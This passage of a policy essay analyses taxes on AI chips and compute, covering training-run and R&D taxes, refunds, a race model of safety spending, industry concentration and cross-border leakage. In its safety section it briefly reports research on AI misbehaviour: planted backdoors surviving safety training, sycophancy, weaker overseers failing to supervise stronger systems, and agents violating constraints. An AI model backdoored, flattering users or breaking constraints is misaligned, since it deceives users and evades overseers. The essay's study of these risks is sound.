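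But Anthropic does not depend only on its earnings. It raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026 and had about $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. An extra $12 billion a year would be painful but affordable. Its commitments are a heavier burden, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that these payments are fixed, while customers can leave at any time.

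For now, I expect a chip tax would reduce inference much more than research at the leading developers. Lost inference revenue would become important for research if investors lost patience, and it would affect developers with weak sales and little cash before it affected Anthropic.

### A steep tax on training runs

A government could instead tax the activity it wants to slow. Around the time of GPT-4, Mowshowitz responded in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* to Brian Slesinsky's proposal to tax each request that a program sends to a language model. Mowshowitz objects that this would mostly discourage useful, low-risk work. It would also favour the largest models, because a more powerful model makes each taxed request worth more. Mowshowitz would rather tax training runs, at a rate that rises steeply with the model's size, compute and data. Developers would then have a reason to get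 more use out of smaller models.

If the tax rose with the square of training compute and a run of 10^26 FLOP owed $10 million, a run ten times as large would owe $1 billion and one a hundred times as large would owe $100 billion. Small developers would barely notice the tax, while the largest runs could cost more than they were ever likely to earn.

Tax officials would have to know how many operations each run used. Records of chip-hours are not enough, because a chip rarely works at full speed. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve between 15 and 35 per cent of their maximum during the main stage of training, so the same number of chip-hours could mean 2.3 times as many operations at the top of the range as at the bottom. Under a squared tax, the developer would then owe 5.4 times as much.

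The steepness of the tax also gives developers a reason to split up their training runs. The total tax on ten runs, each a tenth the size of one big run, would be a tenth of the tax on the big run. A developer could stop partway, declare the model finished and start a "new" run from its weights. To prevent this, the law would have to add up all the compute used to train a model, including the compute used for any earlier models it was built from. It would also need a rule for models that keep learning after release, since their training has no clear end.

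Mowshowitz argues that this tax would still be easier to enforce than a tax on use, because there are fewer things to track and officials can ask whether the maker of any model on the market has paid. I think that is right, but the tax would miss most of the work that advances the frontier. If final runs are a tenth of R&D spending, the other nine tenths go untaxed, and developers could keep looking for algorithms that do more with small runs. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, after increasing training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier generation. Under this tax, GPT-5 would have owed less than GPT-4.5.

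A tax on big runs would still slow some research because, as Calero notes, some methods work only at large scale. Calero's example is models that reason step by step, which experiments on something as small as GPT-2 would not have revealed.

### A tax on R&D compute

Calero would combine caps with a tax on R&D compute as a whole, at rates that rise as a company uses more. Small companies would fall below the tax threshold. The tax changes the order of the cuts described above. If the charge is $10 million a year per megawatt of research, a megawatt has to be worth $10 million a year more in research than in inference, so the developer moves compute from research to serving customers. The developer may later spend some of the extra income on research, which would undo part of the effect.

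Measuring R&D compute is harder than measuring a single run, because R&D consists of thousands of jobs. Calero would count the operations in all of them, including failed runs, since a company could more easily manipulate a count of dollars or chip-hours. Developers already track their compute use closely, so officials could start from those records. As a rough check, they could subtract inference compute from the company's total and see whether the remainder matches the R&D compute it declared. A chip tax would help officials determine the total because, as Mowshowitz notes, taxing hardware also creates a way of tracking it.

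The obvious way to cheat is to relabel research as inference. This is easy because a model does the same calculations when it answers a customer as when it writes synthetic data, attempts practice problems during training, or writes code for the developer's own researchers. Patel expects more and more compute to go to this kind of work. Officials who monitored only the chips could not distinguish this work from serving the public.

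Revenue gives only a rough check on how much computing power a developer uses to serve customers. A developer that earns $70 billion a year from customers might need 1.4 gigawatts to serve them if each megawatt brings in $50 million, or 2.3 gigawatts if each brings in $30 million. Both rates are within the range that Patel gives, so up to 0.9 gigawatts of research could go undetected. Free users, who bring in little or no revenue, would increase this uncertainty.

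Calero would count any compute that the company controls and whose outputs help its R&D, including access it buys to other companies' models. This covers synthetic data and coding assistants. If the law treats related companies as one, the rule also stops a developer from setting up a separate research company, selling it access to a model and recording the work as inference for a customer. But the rule may be too broad. If a developer trains its next model on conversations with customers, the inference that produced them has helped its R&D, so nearly all inference could become taxable. Auditors would need to trace outputs through job records, and a large developer runs too many jobs for them to check more than a sample.

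### Refunds for inference and science

Another approach is to keep the chip tax but refund it for uses that the government does not want to slow. Besides drug development and fraud detection, ITIF names epidemiology and weather forecasting, and Calero worries about systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Claimants, having already paid the tax, would have to prove what the chip was used for.

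If the refund depends on hours of use, the tax is also no longer a sunk cost. A 50 per cent tax on a $30,000 accelerator is $15,000, or about 34 cents an hour over five years. If the owner gets 34 cents back for every hour of inference, an hour of research costs 34 cents more than an hour of inference. Denain and Wu assume that a somewhat older Nvidia chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At those rates, research would cost 11 to 23 per cent more than inference. Officials would have to check the use of every chip in the scheme. Cloud companies pay the tax on chips that their customers use, so the law would also have to specify whether the company or the customer can claim the refund.

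Refunding the tax on inference can backfire when a developer funds its research with revenue from customers. The second developer in the example above would get back $3.9 million for each of its 40 megawatts of inference, or $156 million, and would no longer need to drop any customers. Its shortfall would be $134 million instead of $271 million, and it could cover that by cutting R&D by 13 per cent, half as much as without the refund. A developer with money to spare would shift from research towards inference, as intended, because the refund makes research relatively more expensive. Both kinds of developer would have a reason to report research as inference.

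A refund for science is safer if it depends on who uses the chips rather than on what they compute. Officials can check that a claimant is a university, a hospital or a weather service much more easily than they can interpret its computing jobs. They would have to forbid claimants from renting refunded chips to a developer, and from claiming refunds for a developer's work by calling it a joint project.

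If the refund depended on the kind of work being done, frontier developers could claim it too. Sacra reports that Anthropic has a life-sciences laboratory, where in September 2026 about 950 Claude agents searched biological data for 21 hours and helped identify an enzyme system. That work is both biology and inference, and it would also be R&D if Anthropic used the results to train its next model.

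## What dearer compute does to safety spending in a race

A chip tax makes safety research more expensive too. Researchers who test a model for dangerous behaviour, or train it to behave better, need the same accelerators as researchers who make it more capable. If a developer cuts both kinds of work, its next model will be weaker but less well studied, so it could be more or less dangerous than it would have been without the tax.

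*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a contest between developers who buy compute and divide it between performance and safety.

### The model

Each developer chooses an amount of compute for performance, Xp, and an amount for safety, Xs. Two equations give the results:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the developer's system, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster. Odds of 9 mean a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one. The other symbols are constants.

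| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| A | How productive the developer is at safety work |
| B | How productive it is at performance work |
| α | Percentage rise in s when safety compute rises by 1 per cent |
| β | Percentage rise in p when performance compute rises by 1 per cent |
| θ | Percentage fall in s when performance rises by 1 per cent and safety compute stays the same |
| r | Price of a unit of compute |
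| d | Cost of a disaster to each developer, where the prize for winning is 1 |

The parameter θ represents the trade-off between safety and performance. If θ is positive, more capable systems are harder to make safe. It could be close to zero or negative for a product like a self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it was both capable and safe.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a developer with three times the performance of its only rival has a 75 per cent chance. If there is no disaster, the winner gets the prize and the others get nothing. After a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses d. In the main version of the model, each developer can cause a disaster independently, so if two developers each have a 90 per cent chance of not causing one, the world has an 81 per cent chance of avoiding one. In the other version,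 only the winner can cause a disaster.

Jensen and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria, in which no developer could do better by changing only its own choices. They found the equilibria by computer and checked their claims at a limited number of parameter values, so the results are observed patterns rather than proven theorems.

### When a higher price raises safety

For identical developers, a higher price of compute raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. Substituting the first equation into the second shows why:

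s = (A ÷ B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both amounts of compute by c, the odds change by a factor of c^(α−θβ). Cutting compute therefore raises the odds when θβ is larger than α.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and the developer halves both inputs. If θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by a factor of 1.19, and a 90 per cent chance becomes 91.5 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to 0.84 times their old value, and the chance drops from 90 to 88.3 per cent.

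Halving both inputs simplifies the full equilibrium response, in which developers also change how they divide their compute between safety and performance. The full response changes the chance by less. For two identical developers who lose only the prize in a disaster, doubling the price of compute cuts purchases by about half and moves the chance from 90 per cent to either 90.8 or 88.8 per cent. Developers who have become safer gain less from further safety work, so they shift some compute to performance, and developers who have become less safe do the reverse.

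If chips make up 60 per cent of the cost of compute, a chip tax of 167 per cent, fully passed on, would double the price of compute. A moderate tax would change safety by only a fraction of a percentage point in this example.

### How fast safety gets harder

To keep s constant as performance compute grows, safety compute must grow in proportion to Xp^(θβ/α). That exponent is above 1 exactly when θ is above α/β. A tax on compute therefore improves safety in this model if the compute needed to keep models equally safe grows faster than performance compute.

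Jensen and colleagues had little evidence on this in 2023. Canale (2026) has since measured some of these exponents in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*. One measurement uses public data on adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on examples of them. The data cover eight text classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion weights. The compute needed to cut the attackers' success rate to 10 per cent grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 0.78). The compute used for the original training grew in direct proportion to size, so the compute needed for defence fell from about 0.3 per cent of that amount for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent for the largest.

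An exponent of 0.60 corresponds to θ = 0.6 in the example above. With that value, halving both inputs would lower the chance of avoiding disaster from 90 to 88.7 per cent, so on this evidence more expensive compute makes developers less safe.

The evidence does not cover the dangers that motivate a chip tax, though, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. In a second experiment, on models with up to 72 billion weights, Canale found exponents of −0.05 for correcting false answers and 0.48 for correcting risky stated attitudes. Both estimates moved closer to 1 among the larger models. The exponent for sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them, was 0.89, too uncertain to show whether it is above or below 1. A planted backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a secret trigger, survived general safety training at four of five model sizes. Canale also proves that when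 several such problems add up, estimates based on small models are too low for large ones, because the fastest-growing problem comes to make up most of the total.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives some reason to think θ is positive. It studies weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones in four games. When the stronger system was rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, supervision succeeded 52 per cent of the time in a debate game and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other three. The rates fell further as the supervised system got stronger. These results suggest that safety gets harder as AI systems get stronger, but they don't show that it gets harder fast enough for a tax to help.

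Developers may also differ in θ. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares models within two families and finds that the larger models behaved worse than the smaller ones in one family and better in the other.

The threshold also depends on α, which is low if safety progress comes mostly from people thinking and takes little compute. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.5, a tax would raise safety whenever θ was above 0.2. But if AI systems take over more of the safety research, α will rise, and expensive compute will hurt that research more.

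### When developers pay different prices

Even a uniform tax may affect developers unequally, since some already own more chips or can make their own more cheaply. Jensen and colleagues study a subsidy to one developer, which gives it the same kind of advantage as a tax that falls only on its rivals.

If the developers start out equal, a small discount for one of them lowers overall safety unless θ is low. A very large discount brings the chance of avoiding disaster close to 100 per cent, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of the work, Jensen explains that a small lead can be especially bad because followers may give up safety for performance to catch up. A tax exemption that gives one frontier developer slightly cheaper chips could therefore make the race more dangerous.

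Some experimental evidence suggests that followers take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, and unsafe moves raised the chance of a setback at the end. Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe moves more often. But this finding came from an exploratory analysis after the planned hypotheses had failed, and the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players responded more consistently to their opponent's previous move, choosing unsafe moves more often when the opponent had just made one.

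When one developer gets twice as much performance from the same compute, the best policy depends on θ. If θ is high, subsidizing the stronger developer does less harm than subsidizing the weaker one, but no subsidy is better still. If θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better. A tax whose rate rises with a developer's size would narrow the gap between leader and followers. When θ is high, the narrower gap adds to the pressure to cut corners, while the higher price of compute reduces that pressure.

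Helping the more cautious developer does not always make a race safer. Jensen and colleagues find that it reliably does when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost trivially easy. If the developers differ instead in how much a disaster would harm them, it is often better to subsidize the one it would harm less. That developer would cut corners on safety if it fell behind, while the more cautious one would be more reluctant to.

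### Taxing unsafe conduct

Jensen concludes in a summary that changing the price of compute does not look especially promising, and that taxes or subsidies that depend on conduct, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, are probably much better. The equations support this. The table starts from a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, with α and β at 0.5, and shows the effect of halving different parts of a developer's compute.

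| Compute cut by half | Chance of avoiding disaster if θ = 0.5 | If θ = 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both performance and safety | 88.3% | 91.5% |
| Performance only | 91.5% | 93.8% |
| Safety only | 86.4% | 86.4% |

Cutting only performance compute raises safety whenever θ is above zero, so a tax on performance work can raise safety even if θ does not exceed α/β. But officials would have to tell performance work from safety work, and some work is both. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, makes it safer and more useful. Auditing the finished model avoids the need to classify the work. A compute cap could similarly reward safety by giving larger allowances to developers whose safety cases regulators approve.

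Penalties for unsafe development can also be excessive. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which developers who skip safety precautions move faster but may lose everything in a disaster. Safe developers can penalize an unsafe rival by slowing it down, but doing so also slows them somewhat. The penalty resembles a tax on unsafe development, except that competitors impose it.

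Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the chance of disaster is above 78 per cent, developers choose safety without any penalty. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they would all be better off developing safely, but those who skip precautions win. Penalties can correct this. Below 33 per cent, developers as a group do better by taking the risk, so strong penalties hold back worthwhile innovation. Rewards for safe development don't have this drawback, so Han and colleagues prefer them when the risk is unknown.

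These thresholds count only the developers' own gains and losses. A disaster that could kill members of the public would justify precautions at far lower risks, so over-regulation is less of a worry for frontier AI than the 33 per cent figure suggests. Another option, from *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), is to let developers choose whether to make a safety pledge and penalize only those who break it. A government could refund part of a chip tax to developers who make such a pledge, then reclaim the refund and charge a penalty if they break it.

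Developers may respond to safety rules by racing harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three laboratories racing through an 18-month period that ends with AI that outdoes the best human experts, the same period as in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the main illustrative example, the laboratories use 5 per cent of their compute for safety and 50 per cent for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. If a rule raises every laboratory's safety share to 25 per cent, the risk falls only to 53.6 per cent, because the laboratories take compute from customers and raise their capability research share to 75 per cent. Combining the same safety share with a common limit on capability research lowers the risk to 4.1 per cent.

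Making developers liable for disasters would change their incentives more directly than a chip tax would. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that the race will stop only if developers bear enough of the losses if it ends in ruin. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a developer's gain from a small improvement in safety is proportional to its chance of winning plus d, its losses from a disaster beyond the prize itself, as a fraction of the prize. For two equal developers who would otherwise lose only the prize, liability worth half the prize would double that gain.

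### Time, customers and the number of rivals

Jensen and colleagues leave out time, the main thing a chip tax is meant to provide. In their model, developers produce safety from compute alone, so losing compute can help only by making systems less capable. Gan, by contrast, assumes that safety knowledge accumulates month by month, at a rate that depends on the share of compute that goes to safety but not on the total.

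If all three of Gan's laboratories had half as much compute and the same incentives to race, they would be delayed by about nine days, because they would raise the share of compute they devote to research from 50 per cent to the maximum of 95 per cent. If they kept that share at 50 per cent, the delay would be four months, as in the earlier calculation, and the risk would fall from 75 to about 66 per cent. The model exaggerates how readily a real developer would abandon its customers, because Gan's laboratories earn nothing from theirs. Still, the example shows how a tax could halve the number of chips without giving safety researchers much more time.

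Real developers also compete for continuing profits as well as a single prize. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that earn profits until a disaster ends them, while safety research outside the firms advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the danger is low, but can hold each other to a safe pace without regulation when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome is possible. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, but even very fast progress does not rule out racing. A tax that lowered the firms' top speed would make safety progress relatively faster, but it would also delay their profits, and firms that discount future profits more heavily are more inclined to race.

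The number of developers also matters, but the model of Jensen and colleagues holds it fixed. A tax that drove one developer out could make the others less hurried. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. These figures assume that an extra laboratory adds danger only if it makes the others do more research.

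*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving every firm more resources always brings human-level AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical level. With only a few firms, extra resources may let each one spend more on safety as well as speed. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources". A chip tax could therefore reduce risk by driving out a competitor, but it could also leave so few developers that expensive compute makes the remaining ones less safe.

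## Who ends up with the compute

Under a flat chip tax, a start-up and a frontier developer pay the same percentage, but the frontier developer can usually afford it more easily. If chips become more expensive for everyone, the buyers who earn least from compute drop out first, and the leading developers hold a larger share of the remaining compute. The size of this effect depends on how much of the tax sellers pass on to buyers and on how each firm pays for its compute.

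### Present shares

Based on contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic have already signed, Dylan Patel estimates on the Dwarkesh Podcast that their combined share of new compute will rise from about 30 per cent in 2026 to between 40 and 50 per cent in 2027. To reach 100 gigawatts between them by the end of 2028, they would need 70 to 80 per cent of that year's new compute. Patel thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get it, roughly two to four times the present price.

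Their share of all working chips is smaller. Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The last column compares these estimates with a world total of about 16 million.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Share of world total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
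| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38 per cent of the world total. That total is based on the assumption that chips go into service three months after delivery. If they take six months, Epoch AI puts the total at 12 million, and the five used about half.

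Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, but other companies use much of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so it lists most of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use under their cloud providers.

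Universities have very little compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Good estimates of start-ups' share don't seem to exist, but start-ups now face harsher terms. Wallstreetcn's *硅谷AI现状* (2026) reports that some cloud companies now want multi-year contracts, up to 30 per cent of the money upfront, and sometimes a guarantor.

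### How a tax outbids the small firm

Suppose a megawatt of compute costs $13 million a year. A leading laboratory earns $50 million from it and a small firm earns $18 million. A 77 per cent chip tax, passed on in full, adds about $6 million to the cost. The laboratory's surplus falls from $37 million to $31 million, while the small firm's surplus of $5 million becomes a loss of $1 million, so it stops buying. A smaller tax could also make the firm stop buying, because it has to pay its staff out of the $5 million.

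The comparison somewhat overstates the laboratory's financial position, because its revenue averages only $20 million per megawatt when its research compute is included. The tax would then leave it with $1 million per megawatt. It would probably keep buying chips because investors expect its research to pay off later, but few small firms could raise money on that basis.

What happens to the small firm's chips matters as much as its exit. The next table assumes a 100-megawatt market in which leading laboratories buy 30 megawatts, small firms like this one buy 20, and buyers who can afford the tax buy the other 50.

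| Case | Leading laboratories | Small firms | Other buyers | Total | Laboratories' share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 30% |
| Buyers pay the tax, and makers produce fewer chips | 30 | 0 | 50 | 80 | 37.5% |
| Supply is fixed, and sellers absorb the tax | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 30% |
| Supply is fixed, buyers pay the tax, and laboratories take the spare chips | 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50% |

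If sellers absorb the tax, as they probably would during the present shortage, chip prices don't rise for small firms or anyone else, so neither the total amount of compute nor each firm's share changes.

In the last row, the tax gives the leading laboratories two thirds more compute than they would have had without it, which is the worst result for anyone who wants to slow frontier development. This could happen if most of the customers now waiting for Nvidia's chips are laboratories, because they would replace the buyers the tax drove away. Real firms would respond less sharply, since a small firm might keep the half of its chips that serves its best customers.

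Small firms may be outbid even without a tax. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of a 30 per cent rise in the price of a GPU-hour during early 2026. If the price of compute reached even the bottom of Patel's range for 2028, $25 million per megawatt, the small firm in the example would have left even without the tax. But Patel expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt at the end of 2027, and at such prices a $6 million tax could decide whether many small firms survive.

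Recent reports suggest the shortage is easing. Parekh reported at the end of November that Anthropic was handing back chips and SpaceX was cutting its rents. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* quotes brokers who say some start-ups rented too many servers and are quietly looking for someone to take over the extra ones. If this continues, Patel's August forecast for the two leaders may prove too high. Spare capacity would also make it harder for cloud companies to pass a tax on to customers at first, though it would give chip makers a reason to cut production later.

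### Credit, contracts and rent

Large developers can get compute built for them by promising to rent it. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that the tenant's promise to pay lets other companies finance the buildings and chips. According to Patel, a cloud company finds a customer, then borrows against the signed contract. Meta and SpaceX are exceptions, because they can build first and look for a tenant afterwards.

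A start-up's promise to pay is worth much less to a lender, which is presumably why cloud companies want a deposit. Suppose a start-up signs a $10 million contract and pays 30 per cent in advance. If the 77 per cent tax is passed on in full, the contract costs $14.6 million and the deposit rises from $3 million to $4.4 million. The start-up needs the extra $1.4 million before it has served any customers.

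Long contracts can also protect a large tenant from a new tax. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $451.6 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, which are mostly for computing, fall before the end of 2030. If such a contract fixes the rent and has no clause about new taxes, the landlord would have to pay the tax on any chips it had yet to buy. But some large contracts are easy to end. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, which SpaceX could use to ask for a higher price.

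Firms that rent by the hour or the year would pay sooner, because a tax that makes new chips scarcer also raises the rent on old ones. Rents can change quickly. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Wallstreetcn. For a start-up renting 100 of them, the annual bill would rise from about $1.5 million to $2.1 million. If a tax caused such an increase, the extra rent on old chips would go to their owners, and five companies own most of those chips. A tax on new chips could therefore make the largest cloud companies richer, at least until their existing chips wore out.

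The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* describes small firms that used to lease capacity and resell it, but are now buying their own chips because they struggle to find enough to lease. Under a chip tax they would have to pay the whole tax up front, about $23,000 on a $30,000 accelerator in this example. In July the start-up investor Y Combinator set up a GPU cluster for the companies it backs, which gives them a stronger bargaining position than each would have alone. Pooling like this helps firms get credit, but it would not reduce the tax.

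### Allowances, rising rates and academic credits

The simplest way to protect small firms is to exempt a fixed amount of each firm's compute. If the first 20 megawatts were free of tax, a firm with 10 megawatts would owe nothing, while a developer with 5,000 would pay tax on 99.6 per cent of its compute. The allowance would save each firm up to $120 million a year, which would matter far more to a start-up than to Anthropic.

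Rates could also rise with a firm's total compute. For this reason, Calero wants a tax on R&D compute to start above a threshold. The table applies the idea to all compute. A firm would pay nothing on its first 20 megawatts, $3 million a year on each megawatt from there to 500, and $6 million a year on each one above 500.

| Firm | Yearly tax | Average per megawatt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 megawatts | None | None |
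| 200 megawatts | $540 million | $2.7 million |
| 5,000 megawatts | $28.4 billion | $5.7 million |
| The same 5,000 megawatts, split among ten firms | $14.4 billion | $2.9 million |
| The same 5,000 megawatts, split among 250 firms | None | None |

In the last two rows, the largest developers have a strong reason to split up, at least on paper. Faivre and Cen warn that size thresholds encourage this, though they add that breaking a company into specialised firms isn't always bad. It would be bad for a tax meant to slow the frontier if the new firms kept sharing models and research. Calero would add together the compute of related companies. That rule would have to cover exclusive access to a model's weights as well as common ownership, because two firms with different owners can still share a model by contract.

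A rule can also err by attributing too much compute to a developer. When Amazon runs Anthropic's models for its own cloud customers, Patel counts that compute as Anthropic's. Epoch AI leaves it out of its main estimate, and thinks that including inference on other companies' clouds would raise Anthropic's total by roughly a quarter. For a developer with 5,000 megawatts, a difference of that size would change its tax by $7.5 billion a year.

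Renting creates an even larger problem. If the rate depended on how many chips the buyer owns, Amazon and Microsoft would pay the top rate and pass it on to every tenant, including start-ups and universities. Anthropic, which owns few chips, could qualify for a low rate on any it bought. That could matter soon, because Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that the company plans to set up its own data centres. The rate would instead have to depend on who uses the chips, which cloud companies would have to report. A single payment at the factory gate would be a poor way to collect such a tax, since the same chip might serve a start-up one year and OpenAI the next. A workable version would probably collect the top rate at sale and refund cloud companies each year for the compute they rent to small users. The law would also have to make cloud companies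 pass the refund on to those users.

Exemptions help academics much less. A researcher with no cloud budget gains nothing from a tax exemption on cloud computing. Credits that pay for compute are more useful, and a chip tax could easily fund them. In the earlier example where Nvidia absorbs a 50 per cent tax, the government collects about $143 billion a year. One per cent of that would buy about 48,000 accelerators at $30,000 each, but would not cover the buildings and power to run them. The United States already has a body that could distribute the credits, the National AI Research Resource. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes its progress.

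Credits can end up concentrated too. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* finds that between 2014 and 2023 researchers at the most research-intensive US universities used about three quarters of the computing time on national systems. Reserving some credits for other institutions would help spread them, but studying frontier systems at full scale would still be expensive. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be unaffordable for academics. At $2.35 an hour per chip, renting 4,000 H100s costs about $6.9 million a month.

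In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) would reward small firms for efficiency by giving them tradable allowances, which they could sell if they needed less computing than the benchmark allowed. The sales would bring them money, but the buyers would often be large developers, who would get more compute. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a plan in which the state sells permits to build compute and shares the proceeds among citizens, and notes that a narrow group would still own the compute. The same would be true of a chip tax that funded a public dividend.

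Every exemption also gives companies something to lobby for. Faivre and Cen expect large AI firms to press for narrow definitions and special credits, and warn that the result could protect incumbents. A flat tax is harder to manipulate in this way. Similarly, Lifland and colleagues argue that a government cannot easily use a compute-based slowdown to punish a company it dislikes if the same rule applies to all. An allowance of the same size for every firm keeps most of this advantage, while exemptions for named industries or approved companies lose it.

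### The dispute over concentration

Some people who worry about catastrophe would accept a more concentrated industry. Officials can supervise three companies more closely than thirty. Lifland and colleagues propose risk assessors with the same access as employees inside each frontier company, and there may not be enough qualified people to do this at many companies. They suggest limiting existential risk to roughly 1 per cent a month, assuming three frontier companies. If that limit applies to each company separately, six companies would each have to stay near half a per cent to keep the total the same. Fewer rivals may also race less, as in some of the models discussed earlier.

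But a flat tax mostly removes firms that aren't in the race. The small firm earning $18 million per megawatt is more likely to be running someone else's model than training a frontier one. Patel says that almost anyone can make money at today's prices by renting a rack of chips and serving a free Chinese model. Such firms limit what the leading laboratories can charge. If a tax drove them out, the laboratories might earn more from each customer and spend the extra money on research. Companies like Meta and SpaceX, which Patel considers the only plausible contenders for third place, are the rivals whose exit could reduce competition at the frontier. Both have large balance sheets, so a tax high enough to drive them out would probably drive out most small firms first.

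A better argument for losing the small firms is that they are hard to supervise. If a freely available model could help someone build a weapon, fewer companies running it would mean fewer places to check. This argument depends on small firms being a real source of danger, and a tax would drive out the least profitable ones, whatever their safety practices.

The case against concentration is partly economic. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose money pays for more compute. A company that gets far enough ahead may be impossible to catch. The political worry is about control. Bornstein and Bedi ask what happens if the aims of a few companies diverge from the public's, and whether any government could stop a company that had built an AI as capable as people in general. *Commons-Governed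 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that whoever controls the compute decides what gets built and evaluated.

Concentration also weakens the argument about supervision, because regulators need people outside the companies who can check what the companies tell them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* warns that researchers without large amounts of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge claims about frontier systems. A flat tax could leave officials with fewer companies to watch, but also with fewer independent experts to help them. The remaining companies would also have more money to lobby against the tax.

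Supervision and a slower race require that there be few frontier developers, and the cost of frontier research already keeps their number small. Other users of compute can be numerous, so an allowance for small users would give up little safety, provided it was too small for a serious competitor. It is hard to know how small that is. Calero cautions that limiting only the leaders lets followers catch up, which makes some risks worse. Patel estimates that most leading Chinese laboratories each have at most 100 to 200 megawatts of compute in total, yet their models are not far behind. An allowance of 100 megawatts could therefore exempt a company only months from the frontier. Twenty megawatts is safer and would still cover most start-ups and university groups, but the allowance would have to shrink as better algorithms let firms do more with the same compute.

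## A tax in one country and the pace of the world

The estimates so far mostly assume that every chip buyer in the world pays the tax. In practice one government would pass it, probably that of the United States, and chips that American buyers give up can go to buyers elsewhere. Leakage is the share of a national cut in compute that growth abroad offsets:

cut in world compute = cut in national compute × (1 − leakage)

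Both cuts are amounts of compute, not percentages. Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh in August that about 70 per cent of new AI data-centre capacity is being built in the United States. Suppose Americans buy 70 of every 100 new units of compute, and a tax cuts their purchases by 10 per cent, or 7 units. If leakage is 7 per cent, buyers abroad buy about half a unit more, and the world total falls by 6.5 units. If leakage is 60 per cent, they buy 4.2 units more, and the world total falls by 2.8.

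### Where leakage comes from

These two rates follow from the elasticities in the earlier examples. When American buyers cut back, makers lower their pre-tax prices. Foreign buyers then buy more, and makers produce less. For a small tax,

leakage = (1 − a) × εf ÷ [(1 − a) × εf + εs]

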